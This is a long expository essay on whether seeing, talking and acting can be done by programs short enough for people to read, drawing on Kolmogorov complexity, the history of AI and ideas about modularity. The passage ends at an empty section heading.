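# Whether Vision, Language and Open-Ended Control Have Short Programs

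## Program length, faithfulness and reading

Nearly all the programs that now recognise objects in photographs, hold conversations or steer robots through unfamiliar rooms are neural networks, large arrays of numbers called weights that a training process has adjusted on examples. Nobody can read these weights the way a programmer reads source code. Some researchers think this is because of the tasks themselves. They argue that any program that sees, uses language or acts in an open world must be too long for a person to read through, whoever writes it and in whatever programming language. Others reply that good organisation can make a long program comprehensible, or that a person can check such a system without reading all of it.

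People in this dispute tend to conflate three questions: how long the shortest program that does the task is, whether anyone could find it, and whether a person who had it would understand it. A task may have a short program that nobody can find, and a program may be short and well known but still baffling. The first question can be stated exactly using a branch of mathematics developed in the 1960s.

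### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a row of ten thousand 1s. Written out, the row takes 10,000 bits, but a one-line loop can print it, and the only part of the loop that grows with the row is the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The digits of π look patternless but also have a short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that saves more than k bits. For example, fewer than one in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

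Changing the programming language changes the complexity of x by at most a fixed amount. One can turn the shortest Java program for x into a Lisp program for x by writing a Java compiler in Lisp and attaching the Java program to it. The Lisp complexity of x therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of that compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction.

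This constant makes small differences in complexity meaningless, because another language might change a figure of 312 bits by more than 312. A difference between a few thousand bits and a few billion remains large under any change between ordinary languages. In a language with a built-in command that recognises cats, the cat program would be one word long, but a compiler for that language, written in an ordinary one, would have to contain the recogniser, so the constant would include the recogniser's length. For the same reason, the length of an artifact has to include every component it calls.

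No program can compute the complexity K(x) of every string x. If one could, a second program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. This second program consists of a fixed part of c bits and the number m, which takes at most about 2 log m bits. So a string of complexity at least m has a program of roughly c + 2 log m bits. For large m that is less than m, which is a contradiction.

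Finding an upper bound on K(x) is comparatively easy. Any program that prints x provides one, and so does a file compressor such as gzip. Trying more programs for longer can improve the bound, but we can't tell in general when we have found the shortest program. Evidence about tasks has the same asymmetry. A working cat recogniser of a million bits proves that the shortest one is no longer than that, while decades of failure to write a shorter one are much weaker evidence that none exists. Mathematical proof offers limited help, because a given set of axioms can't prove that any particular object's complexity exceeds a certain, fairly low limit.

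Conditional complexity, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. This year's map of a city is a large file, but given last year's map it is a short list of changes. Much everyday software is short only in this conditional sense. A ten-line script that sends a photograph to a trained vision model and prints the reply is a short program *given the model*. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task, at a stated level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. It then defines the same quantity for programs that can use a model's weights without counting their length. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. The paper's example is solving grade-school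 mathematics problems with 90% accuracy, which presumably takes a very long program from scratch and may take a far shorter one with access to a pretrained language model. When someone presents a short program for seeing or talking, it is therefore worth checking what its length leaves out.

### Which bits belong to the task

Data usually mix pattern with accident. Grünwald and Vitányi give the case of a long record of the positions of heavenly bodies. One part of its description states the law of gravity and the settings of the observations, and the other lists the measurement errors. Any data can go into this two-part form, first a model and then the data given the model:

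total length = L(model) + L(data | model)

The second term is small when the model predicts well, because encoding an outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The first term holds the structure, which a learner can reuse on new data, and the second holds the noise.

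Only the first term is a sensible measure of how long a task is. A million photographs of cats fill a lot of disk space even after the best compression, but most of those bits record the exact shade of each patch of fur and grass, which a recogniser doesn't need. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the split by training networks of up to 160 million parameters on several kinds of data. For CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images, over 99% of the information was noise to models with that much computing power. Web text contained the most structure of the data tested, but structure was still a tiny fraction of the total. The two quantities can differ by any amount. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) considers a random string of any length followed by zeros forever. The sequence can be arbitrarily complex, yet a program that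 always answers "zero" will correctly predict everything after the random string.

A recogniser only has to map an image to its label, so it needs less than a full model of images. For such cases Finzi and colleagues use a conditional version of their measure. They look for the program that minimises its own length plus the number of bits still needed to specify the labels given the images, and they count only the program's length.

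A program can also lower its error by memorising, which is a reason to look at length and error together. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) does so with a curve called the structure function, which gives the lowest loss on a dataset that any program up to a given length can reach. The curve falls steeply at first because simple rules handle the easy examples. Once the shared structure runs out, a longer program can lower the loss only by storing the remaining answers, which takes one unit of length for each unit of loss removed. If the labels are random, the curve has no steep part. The length that matters for a task is roughly where the steep part ends.

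### Tasks without a specification

We can specify what counts as a correctly sorted list in a line or two, and then check any sorting program against that specification. We have no such specification for recognising a cat, where the standard of correctness is what people say when they look at the picture. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) treats a learning task as implicitly defined by a set of examples and a loss function, and it is hard to see what else could define cat recognition. The range of inputs and the tolerable error rate, which a specification would have settled, therefore have to be decided separately.

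The choice of pictures and the choice of acceptable error rate can both change the program's length enormously. If half the pictures show cats and an error rate of 50% is acceptable, the program "answer yes" will do. If every picture shows either a cat or an aeroplane against a white background, some rule about outlines might get most of them right. People disagree about whether a short program exists when the pictures also include kittens under blankets, cats in fog, lynxes, stone lions, children's drawings and reflections in shop windows, and the program must err no more often than a person does. Their arguments go astray when one side is thinking of the white-background pictures and the other is thinking of this harder set.

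A program can be faithful to human judgement about cats, with an error of up to 2%, say, or to one particular trained network on every input. The second standard is stricter because the program must also reproduce the network's mistakes. A short program that recognised cats well could therefore be a poor description of the network.

### The claim with an error and a time limit

With these choices made, the claim can take a definite form. Fix a task and a range of inputs, with some account of how often each kind of input turns up. Let L(e, t) be the length of the shortest program that gives wrong answers at a rate of at most e and spends at most t steps on each input:

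L(e, t) = min { length of p : error of p ≤ e, running time of p ≤ t }

The claim is that L(e, t) exceeds what a person could read for vision, language and open-ended control when e is near the human error rate and t is feasible on real computers. Relaxing either limit can lower L but never raise it.

The time limit matters more than it may seem to, as perfect play at chess or Go shows. A program can follow every legal line of play from a position to the end of the game and mark each final position as a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. This minimax procedure fits on a page, and the rules of chess, as Finzi and colleagues point out, fit in a few hundred bytes. The Kolmogorov complexity of perfect chess is therefore tiny. But the time the program needs grows exponentially with the size of the board.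 Go on the full board has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A machine that had examined 10¹⁸ positions every second since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10³⁶.

A short brute-force program can play perfect Go if it has unlimited time, but there may well be no short program that can do so within a lifetime. The claim that vision has no short program needs a time limit for the same reason. Nobody has produced a brute-force program for vision, but it is very hard to rule one out if running time is unlimited.

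The choice of time limit t can greatly change L, as AlphaZero shows. DeepMind's AlphaZero system reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a short learning algorithm, with no human games. The training produced a network with tens of millions of parameters. A program that carries out this entire training and then plays is short, and its chess is superhuman (though imperfect), but it needs thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips before its first move. If t is long enough to cover the training, L is small. If the program has to move within seconds of starting up, it cannot train first, so its length must include the network's weights. The claim is most interesting under the tighter limit, because people want to read the program that actually performs the task.

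Kolmogorov announced a plan to study the length of the shortest program that produces x within t steps, now written Kᵗ(x), but according to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) he published nothing more about it. Kᵗ is less cleanly defined than K, because the number of steps depends on the kind of machine and there is no uniquely right kind. This matters little here, because simulating one machine on a well-chosen universal one increases running time by a factor of only about log t, according to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022).

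Finzi and colleagues also observed a trade-off between program length and running time in an experiment. They took a row of cells that changes step by step under a simple fixed rule and trained networks to predict the row 64 steps later. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others wrote out an intermediate row every four steps, which brought them closer to applying the rule repeatedly. With modest computing power the direct networks did better, and as the power grew they learned more and more structure, apparently including which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Past a certain threshold the step-by-step networks did better, and the estimated length of the best model fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues regard this situation as uncommon, because a brute-force solution was feasible. For natural data and ordinary amounts of computing power, they expect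 models to learn more structure as that power grows. Chess and the row of cells therefore justify including a time limit t in the claim, but they give little reason to expect a short program for vision at any practical t.

Even a short, fast program may be impossible to find, so a proof that vision has one would leave open whether anyone could obtain it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the problem of deciding whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within a given time. Trying every such program is always possible in principle, but at s = 300 there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows whether a fast general method exists, and modern cryptography assumes that none does. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that expands a short secret key into a long string. If the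 usual conjectures hold, no efficient test can distinguish that string from coin flips. Someone with the key has a short program for a string that looks random to everyone else.

### Short programs and readable ones

If someone found the shortest program for a task, it would probably be horrible to read. Grünwald and Vitányi observe that a shortest program contains no redundancy. Readers depend on redundancy such as descriptive names, comments and recurring conventions, which improve a program even though they make it longer.

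*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a philosophical account of how understanding relates to compression, discusses a small, complete example from logic. Ordinary propositional logic uses several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that they can all be defined with a single connective, "not both", written here as ↑. Four years later Jean Nicod found a single axiom in this notation from which the rest of propositional logic follows. The axiom fits on one line, but almost everyone finds it opaque. Ordinary statements also become longer in this notation. "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" takes up most of a line. In terms of the two-part description, shortening the model has lengthened the statements people express with it.

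Queloz and Beckmann also compare two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's record of two decades of planetary observations. Johannes Kepler reduced it to three laws, while a stenographer could have copied it out in shorthand. Only Kepler's version helps anyone predict where Venus will be next month, because it uses regularities in the planets' motion rather than in the notation. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression accompanies understanding but is not the same thing, and that human theories tend to be brief and principled partly because people have to display and teach them. Where accuracy is the main pressure, they expect "opaque understanding", which predicts well but which nobody can follow. Their explanation is philosophical and not based on measurements, but it fits how neural networks are trained, since training rewards correct answers and not legibility.

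A beginner could read the whole minimax program for chess in an afternoon and understand every line. The beginner would then know exactly what the program does, but not why a particular bishop move wins, except that the search came out that way. A large payroll system is nearly the opposite. It may run to a million lines, yet an accountant with a question about overtime can find the right page and understand it.

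A small L(e, t) would not guarantee that a person could understand the program. But if L(e, t) is so large that a person could not read the shortest adequate program in full, they could not read any other adequate program in full either, however clearly it was written. The limit depends on the reader's speed and patience, but tens of millions of parameters are too many for anyone.

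## The argument that these tasks have no short program

The argument that L(e, t) is large rests on how much information a competent program must contain. Recognising objects, following a conversation and making tea in a strange kitchen all depend on facts that don't follow from any general principle, such as what a stapler looks like or which words are rude. If a task needs millions of these facts, any program for it has to contain them in some form, however it is written. People working on translation, vision, neuroscience and machine learning have made versions of this argument since about 1950.

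### The box in the pen

The best-known early version concerns translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Any reader knows that this pen is the enclosure, because a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Dictionaries and grammars don't contain this information, and the neighbouring words don't reliably settle such cases. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" consist of the same words, so a rule that chooses the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" appears nearby will get the second sentence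 wrong.

Colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this absurd, because the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. But he admitted that people infer these facts and don't store them, which weakens his point considerably, because a short rule for comparing numbers generates the whole infinite list.

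The sizes of boxes and pens are partly like this too. A program that has to tell which of any two objects is usually bigger, given 30,000 kinds of object, faces about 450 million possible comparisons, but it can make them all from a table of 30,000 typical sizes. The table is harder to shorten, because knowing the size of a stapler barely helps predict the size of a canoe. Program length therefore depends on how many facts the program can't work out from others.

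Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen" in his story. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) described a small but growing minority who were quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator. Today's language models handle his sentence easily, so he was wrong about what people could build. But these models use billions of weights trained on a large part of the web, which is close to the encyclopedia he dismissed.

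He also described what earlier writers had called the "80% fallacy". A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and a program that cuts these to about eighty seems to have solved most of the problem. In his view, the remaining fifth of the job would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and a few per cent would remain impossible. Later versions of the argument rely heavily on these remaining cases.

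### Language without elegant laws

By 2009 the systems that worked best on language were also very large. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) contrasted language with physics, where short formulas such as f = ma explain a great deal. They pointed out that an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages, and that English has hundreds of thousands of words and gains new ones every day. At Google, where all three worked, translation systems then consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases. Engineers added general rules only where these did better than memorising, as with dates and numbers. Simple models with a lot of data repeatedly outperformed elaborate models with less, and discarding rare events almost always did harm, because much web data consists of "individually rare but collectively frequent events".

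Phrase tables have since been replaced by neural networks, which generalise much more, so some of the size of the 2009 systems came from the method rather than from language. The point about rare events doesn't depend on phrase tables and has held up better. Halevy and colleagues also suggested that the required knowledge is finite. They argued that although the number of possible sentences is unlimited, people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples may nearly cover a task.

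Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) extended the argument from language to all of AI. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), described how researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision built their own knowledge into programs, and how general methods that used more computation then outperformed those programs. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect a complex outside world. He argued that people should build only the methods that discover this complexity.

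Sutton's examples are mixed evidence about program length. By his own account, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used a simpler approach than programs full of human chess knowledge, relying on computation instead. Vision fits his conclusion better, since a vision network has a simple design but training fills it with a lot of content. Sutton also requires only that learning methods find good approximations, so even on his view an agent can leave out most of the world's complexity.

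### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Bar-Hillel was writing about what engineers could achieve and Sutton about what they should try. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, put the argument in terms of compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows of a similarly short list of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to explain strong play in instructional books, largely without success. More compressed programs for such domains tend to perform poorly. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with the full range of human abilities to be even harder to compress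 than a Go network or an image classifier, because people can both play Go and recognise objects.

Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example of everyday knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Presumably nobody is born knowing any of this, and there are similar facts to learn about every other kind of object. Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain compactly, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of its individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. Averaging works badly for knowledge too, because knowing a fact about balloons doesn't remove the need to know one about staplers.

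A program might need to be long for different reasons in the Go and balloon examples. If a strong Go program has to be long, that is only because it must move too soon for exhaustive search. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this by referring to the "instantaneous valuation" of a position. No reasonable amount of computation would derive the colour of the balloons in a song from general principles, so a program must either contain that fact or get it from outside. The balloon example is therefore more relevant to vision and language, while Go mainly illustrates what a heavy tail is.

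The quantities in this argument are very rough. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and they suggest that people know certainly more than a few bytes about each, and possibly megabytes. At ten bytes per category the total is 300 kilobytes, about as much text as a short novel. At a megabyte per category it is 30 gigabytes, or about fifty thousand full-length novels. A person could read the short novel in a weekend, so whether the knowledge is too long to read depends on where in this range the true figure lies. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually find a compact way to describe trained networks, and they suggest looking for a proof if this is impossible. In the meantime, they recommend that neuroscientists study how brains learn.

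### Whether the matrices are to blame

The general claim depends on the difficulty coming from the tasks rather than from neural networks themselves. Critics of deep learning often complain of "giant inscrutable matrices", the blocks of numbers that hold a network's weights, and want to build AI out of something more legible. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), argues that another kind of model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would obviously be no simpler. People write about everything that exists and a good deal that doesn't, and a model that predicts their writing has to represent all of it. On this view, the difficulty comes from the domain and would remain if the model were made of rules or ordinary code.

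This step is needed to extend the argument from neural networks to every possible artifact, but 1a3orn offers it as a confident prediction, not a proven result. The prediction is that any equally good model would be very hard to understand *at first*, not that nobody could ever understand it. 1a3orn thinks people can eventually understand anything, and cites cases where researchers have already worked out parts of networks.

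AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that the weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could keep in mind would take less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, it should be possible to make the model far smaller. Shortening the description loses the edge cases, which are often where the risks are.

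This argument is persuasive for explanations that must be faithful on every input, because such an explanation would be able to replace the model. It is less persuasive for partial explanations, because a paragraph might correctly predict when a model refuses a request without helping anyone build a smaller model.

### The premises

Together these writers supply an argument that runs roughly as follows:

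1. The world holds a very large number of independent facts, meaning facts that do not follow from one another or from a short list of principles.
2. Competent seeing, talking and acting depend on these facts.
3. Most of the facts matter only rarely, but the rare cases add up to a large share of the task, so a program that ignores them will make many more mistakes than a person does.
4. A program that gets these cases right must store the facts, and storing them takes about the same number of bits in any format.

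Any program that does these tasks well is therefore long, whether it consists of weights, rules or code. If there are enough facts, it is also too long for a person to read.

The part of premise 4 about formats follows from the counting argument that shows most strings have no short program. Suppose a task depends on N yes-or-no facts, none of which gives any clue to the others, and the program must get them all right. The answers could be any string of N bits, so a program in any given language will almost certainly need about N bits to hold them. A cleverer notation can't shorten the program if the facts are independent and the program needs them all. Premises 1 to 3 are meant to establish those two conditions, and the evidence for them differs between vision, language and control.

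### Vision

John von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, considered how to describe in words what a triangle looks like. Describing triangles with straight sides is easy. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles that only a patch of shading suggests. Each addition makes the description longer, and von Neumann suspected that a complete catalogue would be very long and have vague boundaries. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of the general ability to see that two shapes are alike. He saw no basis for saying whether a full account of that ability would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some quite impractical number. He suggested that the wiring of the visual brain may be the simplest description of what it does.

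He put this forward only as a possibility, and some parts of vision do have compact theories. The vision scientist David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed several, including methods for recovering an object's shape from its shading and judging depth by comparing the views from two eyes. Marr called these Type 1 theories because each rests on a clean statement of the problem. A Type 2 theory describes many processes that act at once and whose interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr suspected that separating a figure from its background might be Type 2, since it seems to draw on many facts about how matter holds together.

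Images follow the laws of optics and geometry, so a vision program can do a lot with a few principles. The argument that no short program exists is more convincing for naming what is in the picture, because optics doesn't determine what a stapler looks like or how people distinguish a cup from a mug.

### Language

For language, at least, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) made a rough estimate of how many bits an English speaker has to learn, in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. Their best guess was 12.5 million, within a range from about 0.8 million to 41 million. Word meanings account for 12 million of these. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and used the distances between words in a lexical database to estimate that locating a meaning takes about one bit per dimension. That gives about 300 bits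 per meaning, which they multiplied by 40,000 words and idioms. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, and syntax adds only about 700.

The figure for syntax comes from counting the bits needed to pick the correct grouping of words in each of 111 textbook sentences. It is hard to reconcile with a 1,700-page grammar. The estimate may be much too low, or most of those pages may describe how particular words are used. Either way, most of the knowledge seems to consist of small facts about individual words, as the argument predicts.

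The total is small, though. Mollica and Piantadosi remark that it almost fits on a floppy disk, and as plain text it would fill one very long novel. The estimate also leaves out much, including which words tend to occur together and how people use language in context. Three hundred bits may be enough to tell a balloon from a kite, but they would hardly cover a balloon's associations with clowns and songs as well. So the estimate gives premise 1 some support for language, but it doesn't show that there are too many required facts to read. If there are too many, most of the excess must come from knowledge of the world that people talk about.

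### Open-ended control

A robot that has to make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen needs to know that cups break and kettles get hot. It also needs to know where the household keeps its mugs, which no designer could have stored in advance, but it can find them by opening cupboards. The kitchen is part of the input, so it adds nothing to the program's length, whereas a reference library that the designer had installed would add to it.

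The big world hypothesis is the idea that an agent can't carry a full model of its surroundings. Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024 that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they expect this to remain true as computers grow more powerful, because the world grows more complex along with them.

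Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. They treat the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, like a machine built from cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. Such an agent always has less capacity than its world. They score it by its "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex in itself but predictable from its past experience. They prove that the agent's capacity limits this score and show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could have.

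Their score rewards endlessly new behaviour, so the result doesn't show that making tea requires endless learning. If it did, no fixed stock of facts would be enough, however long the program, but a short program that kept learning might do well. It would have most difficulty at the start, when it could learn how to handle cups only by breaking some.

The argument therefore looks strongest for language. A conversation can turn to any topic, the reply has to come within seconds, and looking around the room won't tell you what an unfamiliar word means or who sang a particular song. The argument looks weakest for control, because the agent can collect many of the facts as it acts. Vision falls in between, and the argument there gets stronger as the number of things to recognise grows.

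### Facts a program could do without

Premises 1 and 2 could both be true and the conclusion still false, because a program that is allowed some mistakes doesn't need every fact. How many facts it can leave out depends on how quickly they become rare. Suppose a task draws on a million independent facts and each question needs exactly one of them. Suppose also that the second most common fact comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A program then needs to store the 750 most common facts to answer half the questions, about 237,000 to answer 90%, and about 750,000 to answer 98%. The argument works well in this case, because 98% accuracy requires three quarters of the facts.

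If the frequencies instead fall with the square of the rank, the second fact comes up a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often. Thirty facts are then enough to answer 98% of the questions. The task still depends on all million facts, but a program that fits on a page does nearly as well as a complete one. Word frequencies follow the slower pattern fairly closely, which favours the argument in the case of language. But they are only a rough guide to how often a task needs each fact, and a program can guess some of the facts it lacks from similar ones it has.

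The number of facts needed is also limited because the program is compared with people, and a program that errs as often as a person needs roughly a person's knowledge. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, by methods that critics have disputed, that human memory holds on the order of a billion bits. Mollica and Piantadosi recount his estimate alongside their own. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about as much text as two hundred novels. One person could read that much over several years but could hardly keep it all in mind.

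### Looking and not finding

Much of the evidence that no short program exists is that nobody has found one. In a 2018 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contained a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". 1a3orn adds that neither evolution nor human engineers have ever produced general intelligence except from huge numbers of simple connected units.

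Marr had already identified the weakness in this kind of inference, writing of clean theories that "failure to find one does not mean that it does not exist". He also warned that a large, clumsy program can obscure a clean theory with many small practical decisions. A failed search is strong evidence against a short program only if the search would probably have found one that existed. Researchers could try only the rules they could think of, and if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, some data have short programs that no practical search would find. The failure to write down rules for pedestrians therefore shows mainly that such rules are hard to find.

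We have a better reason than failed searches to doubt that facts about balloons have a short program, because we know roughly how such facts come about. Somebody wrote a song, a manufacturer chose a material, and clowns took up a habit. These events had little to do with one another, so there is no reason to expect a common rule behind them. This reasoning applies well to songs and the names of things, but less well to the appearance of a pedestrian, which depends a lot on anatomy and optics.

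## The argument from modularity and abstraction

A critic can accept that a program for seeing or talking must store millions of facts and still argue that people could understand it. If its parts are separate enough, a person can read the few that bear on a question and ignore the rest. An encyclopedia holds an enormous number of independent facts, but it is comprehensible because someone who wants to know about balloons can read just the article on balloons. Programmers rely on the same kind of separation. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines, and people who have read only a small fraction of it regularly repair faults in it.

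### Parts that barely interact

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, explained what makes such separation possible in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has its own temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm but the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at one temperature. With 100 rooms of ten cubicles each, an observer needs 1,000 thermometers at the start and only 100 a few hours later.

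Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost as if the others weren't there, and in the long run it responds only to some total or average of what the others do. He admitted that almost no conceivable systems are like this, but thought many real ones are, because most things have little to do with most other things, an idea he called the "empty world hypothesis". If each of 30,000 kinds of object matters to only twenty others, a description needs to mention just 300,000 of the 450 million possible pairs.

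Simon also argued that systems made of stable parts are easier to produce. In his example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 pieces, and each time they add a piece there is a 1% chance that a phone call interrupts them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora first makes stable groups of ten pieces, then combines these in tens, so he loses only a little work at each call. By Simon's calculation, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concluded that evolution would favour hierarchies for the same reason.

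Something similar may hold for neural networks, since training changes them in small steps. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), a yearly update by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, considered a solution with 1,000 parts. The commenter suggested that if the parts are useless until all of them are in place, training time grows exponentially with the total number of parts. If the network can learn them in chunks that each reduce its error a little, the time grows exponentially only with the size of the largest chunk, which might be 50 parts. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics or tested the idea. Learning in chunks also wouldn't keep the chunks separate afterwards, and in one of the commenter's own examples a later chunk joins two earlier ones into a single mechanism. So although researchers have found some modules inside trained networks, this reasoning doesn't establish that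 a whole network divides neatly.

Human designers can separate the parts on purpose. David Parnas showed how in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), using a small program that makes an alphabetical index from lines of text. The obvious design has one module for each step, such as reading, sorting and printing the lines. Every module then depends on how the lines are stored in memory, so changing the storage means revising nearly all of them. Parnas instead had each module hide one design decision from the others, a principle called information hiding. One module stores the lines, and the others get characters from it through a few simple functions. A person can then read the printing module without knowing how the storage works. Parnas pointed out that the two designs could produce identical machine code.

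### Shorter programs and shorter reading

Dividing a program into parts can make it shorter and can also reduce how much of it a person has to read. These effects are easy to confuse because programmers often get both at once.

Suppose a 200,000-line program consists of 1,000-line recognisers for 200 household objects, and the same 600 lines in every recogniser find outlines in the image. Moving those lines into a shared subroutine and adding one line to each recogniser to call it reduces the total to 600 + 200 × 401 = 80,800 lines. This lowers the description length but not the underlying complexity, because the shortest program for this behaviour was already no longer than 80,800 lines. Simon gives a smaller example, describing a grid of 64 letters in 35 symbols by using the blocks that recur in it. If the remaining 400 lines in each recogniser record only what is peculiar to its object,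 such as a stapler or a mug, no further subroutine will shorten them.

Now suppose that each recogniser receives an outline, returns a score and can't affect anything else, and that the program picks the object with the highest score. A user wants to know why the program called a certain mug a cup. The scores show that "cup" narrowly beat "mug", so the user reads those two recognisers and perhaps 50 lines of documentation about outlines and scores, which is about 850 lines in total, or 1% of the program. The interface hasn't shortened the program, and the documentation has made it slightly longer. Without the interface, any other recogniser might have altered the outline or one of the scores, and the user would have to read the whole program to rule this out.

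The saving also depends on the question. Finding out whether *any* of the 200 recognisers relies on the colour of the wallpaper means checking all of them. Members of a team could each check a few recognisers without consulting the others, but the total reading would be the same as before.

### When every part affects the others

Interfaces reduce how much of a program the user has to read only when little information passes through them, and in vision a lot may have to. A blurred cylinder is more likely to be a mug if it stands on a desk than if it lies in a toolbox, so a good program will let its recognisers influence one another. If each of the 200 recognisers can raise or lower the score of every other, there are 39,800 influences. To explain why "cup" scored higher than "mug", the user has to know how the 198 other recognisers changed both scores, and why each of them had its own score,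 which also depends on the rest. The influences add only a table of numbers to the program, but the user can no longer explain the result by reading a small part of it.

Weak influences can add up too. If 199 recognisers can each change a score by half a per cent, they can nearly double it when they all raise it. If each raises or lowers it at random, the net change is typically about 7%, which the user can ignore unless the result was close. *The architecture of complexity*, a later commentary with the same title as Simon's paper, observes that real systems do have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon hoped these would matter less. Simon also suspected that we may largely fail to understand complex systems that have no hierarchy, so the world may look hierarchical partly because we overlook them.

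Another commenter on Wentworth's update gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. Nobody can explain intuitively why it doesn't freeze at −96°C. A diagram of the reasons would have "a zillion arrows going every which way", so no textbook prints one. Textbooks do explain the simulation code that produces the figure, because people can follow the code. A third commenter replied that a rougher question, such as why the figure isn't −108°C, might have an understandable answer. So a system can be comprehensible at one level of precision but not at a finer one. A vision program that has to match human accuracy may need the finer level, at least for its hardest cases.

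### What the reader already knows

"Stop if a pedestrian is about to cross" is a complete instruction for a human driver. It has 38 characters, or about 300 bits. A machine that has only this sentence can't follow it, because it also needs some way to find pedestrians in a camera image and to judge who is about to step off the kerb. In terms of conditional complexity, the rule is short *given the person*. If x is the rule in full working order and y is what the person already has, then, up to a small correction,

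K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x | y)

The sentence supplies only the last term. The driver brings y, which includes a pedestrian detector that took a childhood to acquire.

Readable code depends heavily on abstraction. In a well-organised driving program, a line might call a function named "pedestrian ahead" and apply the brakes if it returns true. A reader doesn't need to open the function, as long as it detects the same things the reader would call pedestrians. If it misses people in wheelchairs, a reader who trusts the name has misunderstood the program, and nothing in the surrounding code reveals the mistake. The function may contain millions of weights, and naming it makes the surrounding code easy to read without making the program any shorter.

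### Short additions to large models

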